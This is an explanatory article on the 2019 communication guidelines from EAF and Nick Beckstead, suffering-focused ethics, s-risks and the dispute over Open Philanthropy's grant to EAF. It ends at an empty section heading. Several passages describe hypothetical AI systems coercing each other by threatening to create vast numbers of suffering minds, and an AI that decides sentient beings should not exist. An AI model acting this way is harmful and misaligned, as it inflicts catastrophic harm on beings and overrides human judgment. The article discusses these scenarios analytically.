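# The 2019 EAF and Beckstead communication guidelines and the dispute over suffering-focused messaging

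## Why two groups of longtermists disagreed about how to discuss the future

In 2019 the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), a charity working to prevent extreme suffering in the far future, and Nick Beckstead, a grantmaker at Open Philanthropy, wrote a pair of guidelines on how to discuss the long-term future. EAF asked writers worried about future suffering to say less about the future being bad overall, and Beckstead asked writers worried about human extinction to say more about futures that go badly. That July, Open Philanthropy awarded EAF $1 million. The philosopher Simon Knutsson alleged that the grant and the guidelines were linked, and that the arrangement served to suppress a serious position in ethics.

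Both organisations belonged to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how people can do the most good with their money and careers. Both were also longtermist, meaning they held that improving the long-term future is a key moral priority. In *The Moral Case for Long-Term Thinking*, Greaves, MacAskill and Thornley defend a strong version of this view, on which the most important feature of our actions is, in many situations, their effect on the long-run future. They argue that an enormous number of people may live in the future, and that what happens to those people matters just as much whenever it happens. This argument does not settle whether a long future would be good.

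Most longtermists worked on existential risks (x-risks), which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined in 2002 as outcomes that would wipe out Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. David Althaus and Lukas Gloor of EAF thought this definition grouped together outcomes that differ greatly in how bad they are. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Reducing Risks of Astronomical Suffering* (2016), they proposed a separate category of suffering risks (s-risks), meaning risks of events that would cause suffering on a cosmic scale, large even compared with the suffering already expected in the future. Some events, such as a permanent and miserable dictatorship, are both x-risks and s-risks. Painless extinction is only an x-risk. An event that created 10²⁵ unhappy beings in a future with 10³⁵ happy ones would be only an s-risk, because ten billion beings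 would still flourish for each one that suffered.

In 2019, EAF's main s-risk concern was threats between powerful AI systems. Suppose two such systems compete for the same resources, and only one cares about the welfare of sentient beings. The other can demand concessions by threatening to create vast numbers of suffering minds. The threat works only if the target believes it, so the threatening system has a reason to commit in advance to carrying it out. If the target then refuses, the suffering happens, although neither system wanted it for its own sake. The Center on Long-Term Risk wrote in *Our plans for 2020* that such threats may be among the largest sources of expected suffering. In *Beginner's guide to reducing s-risks*, DiGiovanni calls this deliberate harm "agential" to distinguish it from suffering that arises as a by-product of large projects or through natural processes.

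### How one forecast gives two verdicts

Suffering-focused ethics is a family of moral views that prioritize preventing suffering over creating happiness. People who hold these views don't necessarily expect a worse future than others do, as an invented example shows. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is an 80% chance of a good future, with 100 units of happiness and 5 of suffering, and a 20% chance of a bad one, with 10 units of happiness and 80 of suffering. Expected happiness is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 10 = 82, and expected suffering is 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 80 = 20. Extinction counts as zero. A unit of suffering cancels one unit of happiness on a symmetric view and five on the asymmetric view in the table.

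| | Symmetric (1:1) | Asymmetric (5:1) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value of survival | 82 − 20 = +62 | 82 − 100 = −18 |
| Cutting extinction risk by one percentage point | +0.62 | −0.18 |
| Moving one percentage point from the bad future to the good one, given survival | +1.65 | +4.65 |

Two people who agree on every probability can therefore disagree about whether preventing extinction does good or harm. It does harm once the weight on suffering exceeds the ratio of expected happiness to expected suffering, here 82 to 20, or 4.1. Althaus and Gloor state the general rule that reducing extinction risk is positive only if the expected ratio exceeds one's "normative exchange rate", the amount of happiness one thinks it takes to counterbalance a given amount of suffering. The last row shows why the two can cooperate. Both gain from making a surviving civilisation less likely to go wrong, and the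 one who gives suffering more weight gains more.

Much therefore depends on the forecast ratio of future value to disvalue. Althaus and Gloor report that some prominent effective altruists put this ratio at a million to one, in which case extinction would be a disaster even if suffering were weighted very heavily. Althaus and Gloor thought that figure far too high, but agreed that the ratio was above one and plausibly well above it. A person can therefore arrive at future pessimism, the belief that the future will probably contain more disvalue than value, through a gloomy forecast, a heavy weight on suffering, or a combination of the two.

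Some asymmetric views have no exchange rate. Mogensen's *What does the future ask of us?* describes one that many people find intuitive: adding a person with a good life makes the world neither better nor worse, while adding a person whose life is not worth living makes it worse. On that view, the happy lives in the example add no value, and survival can make the world worse but not better as far as future people are concerned.

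Beckstead had argued against views of this type years before the guidelines. The doctoral dissertation *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (Beckstead, 2013) considers a future in which 95% of people live well and 5% have lives not worth living, and asks whether it could really be worse than a future with no people. A moderate asymmetric view can imply that it is. If the happiness of possible future people gets 5% of its normal weight and their misery gets full weight, and a good life is worth 100 and a bad one −100, the sum is 0.95 × 100 × 0.05 − 0.05 × 100 = −0.25. Beckstead finds this very hard to believe. Many readers will agree, which makes the asymmetric view harder to accept, but the example relies on intuition and doesn't refute the view. Someone with suffering-focused intuitions can answer that 5% of an astronomical population is an astronomical number of wretched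 lives.

### World destruction and replacement

The strongest form of suffering-focused ethics is negative utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that leads to the least suffering. The standard objection is that a negative utilitarian who could destroy the world painlessly ought to do so, because this would prevent all future suffering. The Swedish philosopher Ingemar Hedenius made this point in 1955, and R. N. Smart made it in English in 1958. Effective altruists learned of it through *Why I'm Not a Negative Utilitarian* (2013), an essay that the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote for friends in the movement who were tempted by the view. Ord wrote that a thoroughgoing negative utilitarian would support destroying the world "even by violent means".

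Ord distinguishes four versions of the view. In the strongest, only suffering counts. In the second, happiness also counts but can never outweigh any suffering. In the third, happiness cannot outweigh suffering above some threshold. In the weakest, suffering simply counts for more than happiness. The objection applies even to the weakest version if the forecast is bad enough. With the 5:1 weight in the table, survival scores −18 and extinction scores zero, so extinction ranks higher.

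Knutsson replies that classical utilitarianism, which counts happiness and suffering equally, has a similar problem. He put a draft online in September 2017, well before the guidelines existed (Knutsson, 2017), and the journal *Inquiry* published the final version in August 2019. *The world destruction argument* (Knutsson, 2019) centres on a case in which someone can kill everyone on Earth and replace them with other beings, perhaps genetically altered animals or sentient machines, whose total well-being would be slightly greater. Classical utilitarianism implies that this would be right. Using the invented numbers again, suppose the replacements would have 120 units of happiness and 40 of suffering. Their net value of 80 exceeds the 62 from leaving humanity alone, so the classical utilitarian must kill and replace, while the negative utilitarian must not make this replacement because suffering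 would double. The philosopher Dale Jamieson described a replacement argument as early as 1984, but by Knutsson's account the academic literature barely mentioned it afterwards, while the objection to negative utilitarianism kept circulating.

Knutsson spends most of the paper on the defences a utilitarian might offer, and on whether any of them works better for classical utilitarians. One defence is that killing everyone would almost never be the best act in practice. Knutsson answers that this holds for both theories. A negative utilitarian must consider the wild animals that would go on suffering after human extinction, and the chance that another spacefaring civilisation would evolve. Artificial general intelligence may be among the more feasible means of causing extinction, but it might also spread and create far more sentient beings than it killed, which gives a negative utilitarian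 a strong reason not to use it. A classical utilitarian who trusted its values could see the same expansion as the reason to use it. Another defence, which both camps can use equally well, is that moral people should cultivate a character that rules out mass killing.

Knutsson concludes only that the world destruction argument gives no reason to prefer classical to negative utilitarianism. This does not show that negative utilitarianism is true, and a person who thinks killing is wrong whatever the consequences can reject both theories. Knutsson's argument for this limited conclusion has held up. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering's *Reply to Gustafsson's "Against Negative Utilitarianism"*, Johan Gustafsson, a critic of negative utilitarianism, conceded in a 2022 draft that objections to it "have little force" in choosing between the two theories if similar objections apply to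 classical utilitarianism. He looked for new objections instead.

Parity does not answer Ord's main argument, which is that people willingly accept some suffering for greater happiness. A theory that gives suffering extra weight will therefore condemn some trades that leave everyone better off by their own judgment. Knutsson can avoid this objection only by holding, as the paper does, that there is no positive well-being, only degrees of trouble and its absence. Ord had already called that a "crazy" view of what is good for someone.

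Knutsson (2016) complained that Ord made strong claims to lay readers, including the claim that no mainstream philosopher had ever supported negative utilitarianism, without pointing them to publications that challenged those claims. In its reply to Ord, the Center for Reducing Suffering cites Knutsson's list of academics who had endorsed negative utilitarianism or a similar view, including Gustaf Arrhenius and Krister Bykvist, who described themselves as members of "the negative utilitarian family". By 2019, Knutsson had been arguing for three years that philosophers close to Beckstead presented this part of ethics unfairly.

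### The parties and their relations before 2019

The Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF) developed in the German-speaking world and was based in Berlin until it moved to London in 2019. It raised money from professional poker players, built up local effective altruism groups, and launched an animal advocacy project, Sentience Politics, which it later spun off. Its research arm was the Foundational Research Institute (FRI), which Brian Tomasik, a prolific writer on suffering in the far future, had helped to found. EAF's *Donation Recommendations 2018* described the charity as the only organisation specifically dedicated to reducing risks of astronomical suffering. EAF was small, with a budget of $925,000 for 2019, and drew 80% of its funding from very few donors.

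Open Philanthropy, renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025, was far larger. Its main funders were Cari Tuna and Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Beckstead was its program officer for effective altruism and was close to the centre of the movement. By the time MIRI, an AI safety research institute, interviewed him for *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future* (2013), he had been director of research for the charity Giving What We Can and had joined Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford and the board of the Centre for Effective Altruism.

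The thesis of Beckstead's dissertation is that what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the path our descendants follow over millions, billions and trillions of years. Beckstead reasoned that humanity may survive that long, that the expected value of the future is astronomically great if so, and that even a small expected improvement therefore outweighs ordinary benefits. A suffering-focused reader is likely to dispute the claim about the future's expected value. The thesis is less one-sided than that claim suggests, since it covers any lasting change in how well the future goes, and Beckstead professed no great confidence in it. But Beckstead also judged reducing existential risk to be potentially the most attractive way to shape the future, and had come to rate the suffering of factory-farmed animals as much less important, relative to other causes, than before.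 This change of view was especially likely to divide Beckstead from people who had become interested in the far future through animal advocacy.

In an October essay, Knutsson (2019) recounts volunteering for the charity evaluator GiveWell in 2008, joining its staff of four in 2010, and later chairing the board of Animal Charity Evaluators and working as a researcher at FRI. By 2019 Knutsson was a doctoral student in philosophy at Stockholm University, whose remaining affiliation with FRI ended that summer over the guidelines. Knutsson is thus a well-placed witness but also has a stake in the dispute, having defended in print the kind of view that EAF was asking people to promote less.

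The two camps collaborated little until 2018, according to the Center on Long-Term Risk, despite overlapping philosophical views and a shared concern with AI. The Center says its work on s-risks got less attention as a result. There was some earlier contact. FRI took part in a conversation for Open Philanthropy's investigation into which beings matter morally, according to the *Timeline of Foundational Research Institute*, and Max Daniel presented s-risks at an effective altruism conference in Boston in June 2017. Knutsson recalls hearing that Gloor and William MacAskill, a co-author of the case for strong longtermism above, had once discussed a compromise under which effective altruists would treat suffering as two or perhaps three times as important as happiness. Knutsson did not know whether they agreed on anything. Either weight would have left survival with a positive value in the invented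 example above.

EAF wrote at the end of 2019 that it had spent about four years seeking feedback from the rest of the community and visiting other research groups. In response, it said, it decided to do less public moral advocacy and more research on reducing s-risks, which it considered more pressing anyway, and it encouraged like-minded people to do the same. This is one side's account, written after the guidelines had drawn criticism, but EAF's earlier plans support its description of the shift. For 2018, EAF described FRI's work as "advocacy and research" and listed population ethics among FRI's topics. For 2019, it planned research on decision theory, fail-safe measures and bargaining between AI systems. It was also handing its community building to others, and it reported having laid the groundwork for collaboration with other effective altruism organisations, which it hoped would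 come to fruition that year.

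## What the two guidelines ask writers to do

Jonas Vollmer, Stefan Torges, Lukas Gloor and David Althaus drafted EAF's guidelines in March 2019, and Beckstead wrote a companion set in response. Torges, one of EAF's co-executive directors, sent both to Knutsson on 18 July and, by Knutsson's account, called them a "coordinated effort". Beckstead did not intend to publish his text, and both sides asked recipients to get permission before sharing the documents. EAF published its guidelines that December. Knutsson no longer has the July version of EAF's text, so the earliest available version is from 10 September. Beckstead's text dates from 3 July.

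### EAF's four recommendations

Vollmer, Torges and colleagues (2019) wrote *EAF's Guidelines for Discussing Astronomical Stakes* for effective altruists who prioritise reducing suffering in the long-term future. They ask these writers to minimise the risk that readers start contemplating how to cause extinction, to present suffering-focused views in a balanced way, to promote cooperation and compromise, and to put vivid descriptions of suffering in context. The guidelines cover "all forms of public communication", including personal blogs, social media, meetups, books and scholarly publications. EAF did not claim to speak for everyone with suffering-focused views. Knutsson understood from a conversation with Torges that the guidelines bound EAF's own staff and grantees, but that EAF also meant them for independent researchers and university employees.

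The recommendation about extinction goes furthest. It asks writers to consider whether anybody could conclude from their text that causing extinction, or disrupting efforts to prevent it, might be good, and how other people might distort the idea when retelling it. EAF considered a text particularly risky if it praises attempts to raise extinction risk, draws attention to the option of destroying the world, or suggests a method, and it encouraged writers to reconsider publishing a text with such ideas at its core. The passage links to Knutsson's *The World Destruction Argument* and to an essay by the philosopher Thomas Metzinger about a benevolent AI that decides sentient beings would be better off not existing, apparently as examples of risky content. An academic journal had accepted Knutsson's paper by late July.

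EAF generally advised writers to discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks "without mentioning how the future could be bad overall". It expected this approach to have much the same benefits with fewer downsides, since plenty of articles on the theoretical questions already existed. Writers could also share material privately with researchers, which EAF said had worked well for raising awareness of s-risks.

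Vollmer and colleagues encouraged authors who still wanted to discuss the fundamental questions to "go beyond academic norms" by including some of the best arguments against their own position and, where appropriate, mentioning that effective altruists widely accept those arguments. For questions of value, EAF suggested references such as Beckstead's dissertation, Theron Pummer's paper *The Worseness of Nonexistence*, and a Facebook comment by the researcher Carl Shulman. It also suggested emphasising moral uncertainty, the idea that people should allow for the chance that their ethical views are mistaken, and citing Bostrom, MacAskill, or Greaves and Ord. For forecasts, it suggested essays by Paul Christiano and Ben West on why the future might be good. It trusted authors to choose other sources where these did not fit, for instance in an academic paper.

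EAF added that most researchers who focus on reducing suffering believe "on empirical grounds" that the long-term future will be very positive. If so, few of them would dispute a forecast like the invented one above, with 82 units of happiness to 20 of suffering, but they would disagree with other longtermists about how much weight the suffering deserves. EAF concluded that the best case for working on s-risks rests on fairly strong moral assumptions, or on how few people do the work.

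Writers did not have to lie or distort their views. They could cite an opposing argument without endorsing it, and if they could not reconcile honesty with cooperation, EAF wanted them to choose honesty.

EAF suggested that authors promote cooperation by citing existing work on the subject and acknowledging that people can also improve the long-term future by preventing extinction or helping civilisation to flourish. It hoped others would respond by writing more about reducing s-risks. EAF worried that graphic accounts of suffering or dystopia could provoke rash decisions and mislead readers about how likely a particular outcome is. It therefore asked authors to use them only where the main point required it, with suitable caveats.

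The checklist at the end asks writers to consider, before they start, whether a practical topic would bring most of the benefits, whether a new text adds enough to justify its risks, and whether to write it with someone who disagrees. Before publishing, they should check the text for balance, consider seeking comments from opponents and from Vollmer or Gloor, and "model your least sophisticated reader". If that reader could come away with a gloomier view of the future than the writer's own, the text needs more work. This standard is hard for philosophy to meet, because a careless reader can draw a gloomy conclusion from almost any serious paper on whether happiness can outweigh suffering.

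### The NNT argument

EAF based its advice on a combination of three beliefs that it called NNT. The first is that the future will likely contain more disvalue than value on civilisation's current trajectory (Negative Future). The second is that one should always maximise expected value from one's own narrow perspective, even against common-sense rules and the views of most other people (Naive consequentialist unilateralism). The third is that one should take one's explicit beliefs and goals literally and look for creative, unconventional ways to pursue them (Taking ideas seriously). The argument runs as follows:

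1. People who hold all three beliefs are much more likely than others to do serious harm, for example by obstructing work to prevent extinction.
2. EAF already discouraged naive unilateralism, but some people would adopt it anyway.
3. Taking ideas seriously is a core part of effective altruism, and EAF did not want to discourage it in general.
4. EAF's own work might lead people to believe in a negative future.
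5. EAF could therefore reduce the number of people who hold all three beliefs by advocating the first less and continuing to discourage the second.

Suppose that 10,000 people read about s-risks, and that 20% of them expect a negative future, 1% are naive unilateralists and 30% take ideas seriously. If these traits are independent, 10,000 × 0.2 × 0.01 × 0.3 = 6 readers have all three. Halving the share of either pessimists or unilateralists leaves 3, and halving both leaves 1.5. This arithmetic alone gives no reason to prefer reducing pessimism. Reducing unilateralism would also require changing fewer minds, since halving it means persuading 50 readers, while halving pessimism means persuading 1,000. The traits are probably correlated. If 60% of the unilateralists took ideas seriously, the starting number would be 12, but halving either share would still halve it.

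EAF's case for doing both therefore depends on the fact that it directly controlled how much pessimism it published but could not expect to talk every reader out of unilateralism. This is a reasonable argument for some restraint, but the belief in a negative future might be true, and people deciding where to give money or spend their careers need to know if it is. Discouraging naive unilateralism has no comparable drawback. Vollmer and colleagues did not estimate how many people held the three beliefs, and said they knew of no specific instance of wrongful aggression. Their worry could still be justified, because a single successful attempt would be catastrophic.

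EAF also argued that violence would be self-defeating, because attempts to cause extinction would very likely fail or backfire and would plausibly increase suffering. It added that even failed attempts would damage the whole effective altruism movement. EAF took no position on whether moral advocacy in general is uncooperative.

EAF was also open about its own interests. It thought mistrust would exclude it from the most valuable networks and from work on AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. A bad reputation would also make it harder to recruit exceptional people and attract large donors. In return for good communication norms, EAF expected regular joint retreats with leading alignment researchers, better access to donors and talent, and advice from senior researchers. An organisation with these incentives might adopt such guidelines even if it thought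 the chance of violence was tiny, so their existence is only weak evidence that EAF thought the chance was large.

### What Beckstead asked of other longtermists

Beckstead wrote *Guidelines for Discussing Longtermism and Existential Risks* (2019) mainly for effective altruism organisations that publish on those subjects. He recommended that they raise points that matter to suffering-focused readers, even if those points matter less to the writer. They should acknowledge that humanity might avoid extinction and still end up with a badly flawed future, perhaps one containing great suffering. The possible causes he listed included failures of AI alignment, conflict involving artificial general intelligence, the legacy of flawed cultures, and a single world-controlling power with bad principles. Writers could also mention ways to improve the future besides preventing extinction, such as solving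 the alignment problem or preventing AI arms races. They should not leave readers thinking that longtermism is only about extinction, or that survival guarantees a near-perfect future, unless they mean to argue for those views.

Beckstead also wanted writers to state assumptions that suffering-focused readers might reject. His two examples were that the existence of many flourishing future generations has high value and that future lives will have positive welfare on average. The first is a moral claim that many asymmetric views deny, and the second is largely a forecast. Stating both lets readers see which one they would have to reject to reach a different conclusion about extinction.

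Beckstead recommends, in bold, that writers highlight ideas for reducing astronomical harms where appropriate, such as approaches to AI alignment that aim specifically at reducing harm. He explained that he used bold because this recommendation was especially important to EAF. Writers should follow it only if they find doing so comfortable and plausibly helpful, if the audience might be receptive (he mentions advanced audiences open to unusual ideas), and if they follow EAF's guidelines. The audience condition probably rules out much introductory material, from which many people first learn about longtermism. Under the last condition, a writer who discusses s-risks at Beckstead's suggestion should also avoid saying that the future could be bad overall.

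Like EAF, Beckstead recommended ideas that discourage extremism, including moral uncertainty, moral trade and the unilateralist's curse. In moral trade, people with different values each give way on what matters more to the other. The unilateralist's curse arises when any one of several people can take a drastic step alone. If ten people each have an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging the step to be good, the chance that at least one takes it is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, so each should be slower to act than their own judgment suggests. Beckstead's concern was broader than the NNT argument. He thought any discussion of cosmic stakes "in the vicinity of consequentialism" raises the risk of harmful acts.

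He also listed four readings on s-risks that EAF had recommended and suggested that people writing foundational works on longtermism consider asking someone like Vollmer or Gloor for comments.

Beckstead wanted writers to put promoting the truth ahead of cooperation when they could not reconcile the two. He was more specific than EAF about what would take cooperation too far. He said writers should not treat ideas as more plausible than they believe, discuss hypotheses they consider too implausible to be worth discussing, cite work that does not merit citation, or support proposals they find unpromising.

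Five organisations endorsed Beckstead's guidelines: the careers charity 80,000 Hours, the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Center for Applied Rationality, MIRI and Open Philanthropy. Bostrom, MacAskill, Ord and Shulman endorsed them as individuals. EAF had named two Oxford research institutes that Beckstead also hoped to reach, the Future of Humanity Institute and the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), but neither is among the endorsers. Knutsson reports that on 26 July Torges asked whether he could tell "Nick" that Knutsson did not feel comfortable endorsing the guidelines as an academic, "similar to GPI's reservations". GPI may have thought it improper for a university institute to endorse guidance of this kind, but this passing remark is weak evidence.

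### The shared stance against violence

Both documents contain an almost identical passage on violence. EAF and Beckstead observe that almost everyone regards certain acts as wrong, including some forms of deception, harassment and violence, even though philosophers disagree about why. They then draw a "bright line" against violent acts that are seriously wrong and that common-sense ethics clearly forbids. People who commit or advocate such acts are not welcome in the effective altruism community, whatever good they hope to achieve. EAF asked readers to report them to Vollmer, while Beckstead named Claire Zabel of Open Philanthropy and Julia Wise of the Centre for Effective Altruism as contacts. Both also wanted to hear about anyone seriously considering violence, although neither treated that as grounds for exclusion.

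The examples show how narrowly the line is drawn. Robbing a bank at gunpoint to fund a noble cause crosses it. Stealing a laptop for the same purpose does not, because it is not violent, nor does shoving someone at a conference, because the harm is not severe. Painful experiments on mice in the search for new pain drugs do not cross it, because most people do not regard them as wrong. The case of an activist who breaks into a factory farm and severely injures a guard in self-defence is too unclear to count. None of the examples concerns extinction, the harm that EAF most wanted to prevent.

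Vollmer and colleagues credit these examples to Beckstead in a footnote, so he contributed wording to EAF's document as well as writing his own guidelines. Knutsson suspects that Beckstead also contributed to the advice on pessimism, but the footnote doesn't confirm this.

### One paragraph under both sets of guidelines

Suppose a suffering-focused author drafts this paragraph:

> AI systems will probably run most of the future, and they will fill it with more misery than happiness. Rival systems will threaten each other by torturing vast numbers of digital minds, which will beg for a death that never comes. No amount of pleasure elsewhere can make up for this. It would be better if humanity died out first, so people who work to prevent extinction are making the future worse.

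The last sentence most clearly conflicts with EAF's guidelines, because a reader could conclude that causing extinction would be good. EAF would encourage the author to reconsider publishing a paragraph built around that claim. A civil argument for giving extinction risk lower priority is probably acceptable. When a reader of EAF's plans for 2020 asked about such arguments, Vollmer answered "sure, that seems fine". He was warier of advocacy for voluntary human extinction, which he thought "might inspire riskier content" depending on the framing.

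An author who insisted on keeping the rest would have more to add. The opening forecast would need the case for a good future beside it. The claim that no pleasure can make up for torture would need a strong counterargument, such as Beckstead's example of a world in which 95% of people live well, and perhaps a note that many effective altruists find such arguments convincing. The begging minds would have to go, or come with a caveat about how likely such a scenario is. But EAF would prefer a different paragraph altogether:

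> AI systems may one day come into conflict, and some might threaten to cause suffering to get their way. Researchers could reduce this risk by finding ways for AI systems to bargain peacefully. Preventing extinction and helping civilisation flourish are other ways to improve the long-term future.

An author who expects a terrible future could honestly sign this version, since nothing in it is false. But readers would not learn of this view, so they could not challenge it or act on it. EAF's honesty clause forbids misstating a belief but allows omitting it.

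Beckstead's guidelines would change the original draft much less. They don't ask an author to play down the claim that the future will be bad, and the draft already mentions AI conflict and astronomical suffering. Beckstead would want some mention of moral uncertainty, moral trade or the unilateralist's curse near the claim about extinction. If the audience was receptive, he might also want an idea for preventing the threats. His third condition would then apply, and the author would have to follow EAF's guidelines. The draft does not cross the bright line on violence, because it calls extinction desirable without advocating a violent act.

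Beckstead's advice has more effect on an optimist. Someone who writes that our descendants will flourish for billions of years if we survive the arrival of AI should add that misaligned or warring AI systems could leave a surviving civilisation in misery. A writer who goes on to conclude that preventing extinction is overwhelmingly important should also state their assumptions about the value and average welfare of future lives.

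### How EAF's wording changed

EAF softened its summary before publication. In September it told writers to "discuss practical ways to reduce s-risks" rather than say how the future could be bad. In the public version it told them to "consider discussing" such measures. EAF did not change the fuller advice in the body of the document, which was to write about practical measures without mentioning that the future could be bad overall.

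EAF may have made larger changes in an earlier revision. Knutsson gathers that EAF revised the July text after he criticised it, and thinks the revision may have toned down some of the passages he found most problematic. In November 2019 he asked Torges whether the July version had encouraged writers to "strongly consider" citing certain works, where the September version has "could consider". Torges replied that he could not share further information. Knutsson's recollection is tentative, and only the July text could confirm it.

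In a message of 18 July quoted by Knutsson, Torges wrote that "we will promote future pessimism and s-risks to a lesser extent", in exchange for more attention to the Effective Altruism Foundation's perspective in widely read texts by others. This is blunter than any surviving version of the guidelines. The mention of s-risks is surprising, since the September guidelines encourage people to write about practical ways of reducing them. By the end of the year the foundation described its guidelines more gently, as advice to discuss pessimistic views "in a more nuanced manner" and to focus on practical questions "if possible". The Center on Long-Term Risk later planned to evaluate the guidelines' effects in 2021.

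## The $1 million grant and the charge that it bought silence

Open Philanthropy gave EAF $1 million over two years. Spread evenly, that is $500,000 a year, about half of EAF's 2020 budget of $994,000 and a large sum for a charity that relied on very few donors. Good Ventures, the foundation of Tuna and Moskovitz, dates the award to July 2019 but gives no day, so it is unclear whether the decision came before or after Torges sent Knutsson the guidelines on 18 July.

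Open Philanthropy explained the grant in two short paragraphs on its website. It shared EAF's wish to prevent suffering, but thought that speculative, suffering-focused work "needs to be communicated about carefully" and could otherwise be counterproductive. It had therefore felt "ambivalent" about EAF's work so far, although it had no reservations about some projects. A major purpose of the grant was to encourage EAF and similar grantees to put more emphasis on goals that people with different values share. The explanation, which EAF's staff reviewed before publication, does not mention the guidelines.

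Beckstead and Claire Zabel were the grant's investigators, the staff who examined the case for making it. Both were also involved in Beckstead's guidelines, which he wrote and which named Zabel as one of two contacts for reports of violence.

Knutsson criticised the guidelines to Torges in conversation and to all four EAF authors in writing. On 29 July he proposed that FRI remove him from its website, which it did. He published his essay on 16 October, and EAF released its guidelines in December. In the essay, Knutsson asks whether the grant served partly to silence pessimistic views on ethics and value. He does not answer the question, and says he lacks conclusive evidence for some of the conduct he describes. He does not accuse anyone at EAF of malice. He writes that Torges is a nice guy who wants to help those who suffer and thinks this is the best way to do it. Knutsson cares more about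 what Open Philanthropy and its funders did.

His question involves three claims, and the evidence for each is very different: that EAF designed its guidelines to reduce pessimistic writing, that the guidelines helped EAF get the grant, and that Open Philanthropy made the grant on condition that EAF adopt them.

### Reducing pessimistic writing by design

EAF put this aim in writing, so the evidence for it does not depend on Knutsson's memory of a conversation. In July, Torges wrote to Knutsson that EAF would promote future pessimism "to a lesser extent". In the September version, Vollmer and colleagues proposed "reducing advocacy" for it.

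EAF said it wanted to keep unstable readers from trying to cause extinction. Knutsson doubts that this was the only motive, at least for Beckstead and the philosophers who endorsed his guidelines. Beckstead, MacAskill, Ord and Bostrom have all promoted ideas close to utilitarianism, which can also justify killing for a greater good. Knutsson recalls a self-described classical utilitarian who asked him for career advice and whose goal was a "hedonic shockwave", which Knutsson took to mean filling the reachable universe with pleasure. He argues that people who really feared that talk about ethics leads to killing would also worry about their own writing. He thinks Beckstead and the others mostly fear killing that would prevent a vast future population, and that Beckstead may have exaggerated the danger so that EAF would discourage views that compete with his own.

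But Beckstead's advice on discouraging extremism shows that he did worry about his own side's writing. Someone who believes extinction would be by far the worst crime can also consistently fear it more than other crimes. Knutsson's suspicion that Beckstead exaggerated is based on Beckstead's philosophical views and his position at the funder. Knutsson has no message or document that supports it, and he presents it as a possibility.

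### Helping EAF get the grant

The best evidence for this claim came from the Effective Altruism Foundation (EAF), two months after Knutsson's essay. In its plans for 2020, EAF wrote that it expected its guidelines to increase major funders' interest in s-risks, and it named Open Philanthropy's grant in brackets as part of that interest. The sentence is a little odd, because EAF was describing what it expected to happen, but the grant was already five months old. It seems to mean that EAF thought the guidelines had helped, though EAF may only have been giving the grant as an example of the interest it hoped for.

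Open Philanthropy's explanation fits the natural reading well. A funder that had hesitated because EAF's subject needed careful communication would welcome EAF's rules for it. EAF had also listed better access to donors among the guidelines' expected benefits.

Knutsson goes further, saying he gathered from a conversation with a manager at EAF that Open Philanthropy might not have made the grant if EAF had not written its guidelines. He doesn't quote the manager, and he could easily have taken "this helped" to mean "this was necessary". The December statement supports the weaker claim that the guidelines helped.

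None of this shows that EAF wrote the guidelines for the money. Torges listed other benefits in his message of 18 July. EAF had already given input on important material at 80,000 Hours and on Ord's forthcoming book about existential risk, and Beckstead had invited people to a research retreat that EAF hosted in May. This was apparently the workshop near San Francisco where 21 researchers, from organisations including DeepMind, OpenAI and MIRI, spent two and a half days on how to prevent bad outcomes from AI. EAF reported that participants found the workshop about four times as valuable as their usual work. An organisation in EAF's position might well have accepted limits on its moral advocacy for these benefits alone. By its own account, EAF had begun to cut back on such advocacy before 2019.

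### Whether the grant had a condition

No document or quoted message shows that Open Philanthropy required the guidelines. Knutsson's conversation with the EAF manager would not settle the matter even if he remembered it perfectly, because the grant could have depended on the guidelines without Open Philanthropy making them a condition. For example, a charity might decide by itself to restrain its writers, and a funder might be reassured and make a grant it would otherwise have refused.

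Something in between may be more likely than either. A grantmaker can let a charity know what worries him, and the charity can act on it, without anyone stating terms. Beckstead was well placed to do this because he was one of the two people assessing EAF for a grant and, according to EAF, had worked with it on the guidelines. Torges wanted to tell "Nick" (Beckstead, Knutsson presumes) why Knutsson would not endorse the guidelines, which suggests that Beckstead took some interest in how they were received. Open Philanthropy's stated purpose for the grant would have added to any pressure. If a funder provides two years of support to encourage an emphasis on shared goals, a charity that hopes for renewal has a reason to keep that emphasis, whatever the contract requires.

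On 31 October Knutsson asked Open Philanthropy whether the grant was explicitly or implicitly conditional on EAF writing or distributing guidelines, and whether anyone had told EAF that guidelines would make a grant larger or more likely. He also asked whether Beckstead had influenced EAF's text and, if so, whether he did it as part of his job. Knutsson (2019) reports in *E-mail exchange with the Open Philanthropy Project* that Michael Levine, a communications officer, replied on 5 November that the organisation had nothing to add beyond its grant page. Knutsson then asked whether Open Philanthropy had ever, without saying so publicly, made a grant conditional on the recipient not writing favourably about the idea that the future will be bad overall, or encouraged a recipient not to. Levine gave the same answer on 8 November.

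In *Message exchange with EAF*, Knutsson (2019) says he also asked Torges on 2 November about Beckstead's role, the grant, and whether anyone outside EAF had given opinions on which texts the guidelines should suggest. Torges replied that he couldn't share further information. Knutsson sent a shorter list of questions on 5 November, including whether Beckstead had wanted EAF to recommend his dissertation, and Torges answered that EAF was not interested in engaging with him on the issue. Knutsson summarises these replies and Levine's because neither man answered his request to share them. Knutsson wrote to Beckstead on Messenger and LinkedIn in January 2020 and had no reply by the end of the month.

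Open Philanthropy called openness a core value, and EAF said it strove for full transparency. Both could easily have said "no" if there was no condition, so their refusal to answer counts slightly in Knutsson's favour. But if a funder denies having set a condition whenever it truthfully can, its silence in other cases will reveal that there was one, so a funder may decline to answer even when there is nothing to hide. Knutsson had also quoted private messages in public by then, which gave both organisations a reason to write to him as little as possible.

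Existing documents partly answer one of his questions. Beckstead wrote his own guidelines at least partly in his professional role, since Open Philanthropy endorsed them and requests to share them went to an address at the organisation. It is still unknown whether he also shaped EAF's advice on pessimism as part of his job.

In December, EAF confirmed that it had developed the guidelines with Beckstead and sent its own set to the most active authors, so Knutsson was right that the two sides had coordinated and promoted unpublished rules. Under the heading of mistakes, EAF admitted that it had not sought feedback systematically enough and that some people in its network were unhappy with the result. It had planned only a general update at the end of the year, and now thought it should have published the full text sooner. It did not mention Knutsson or say whether the grant had depended on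 the guidelines.

### The episodes Knutsson cites

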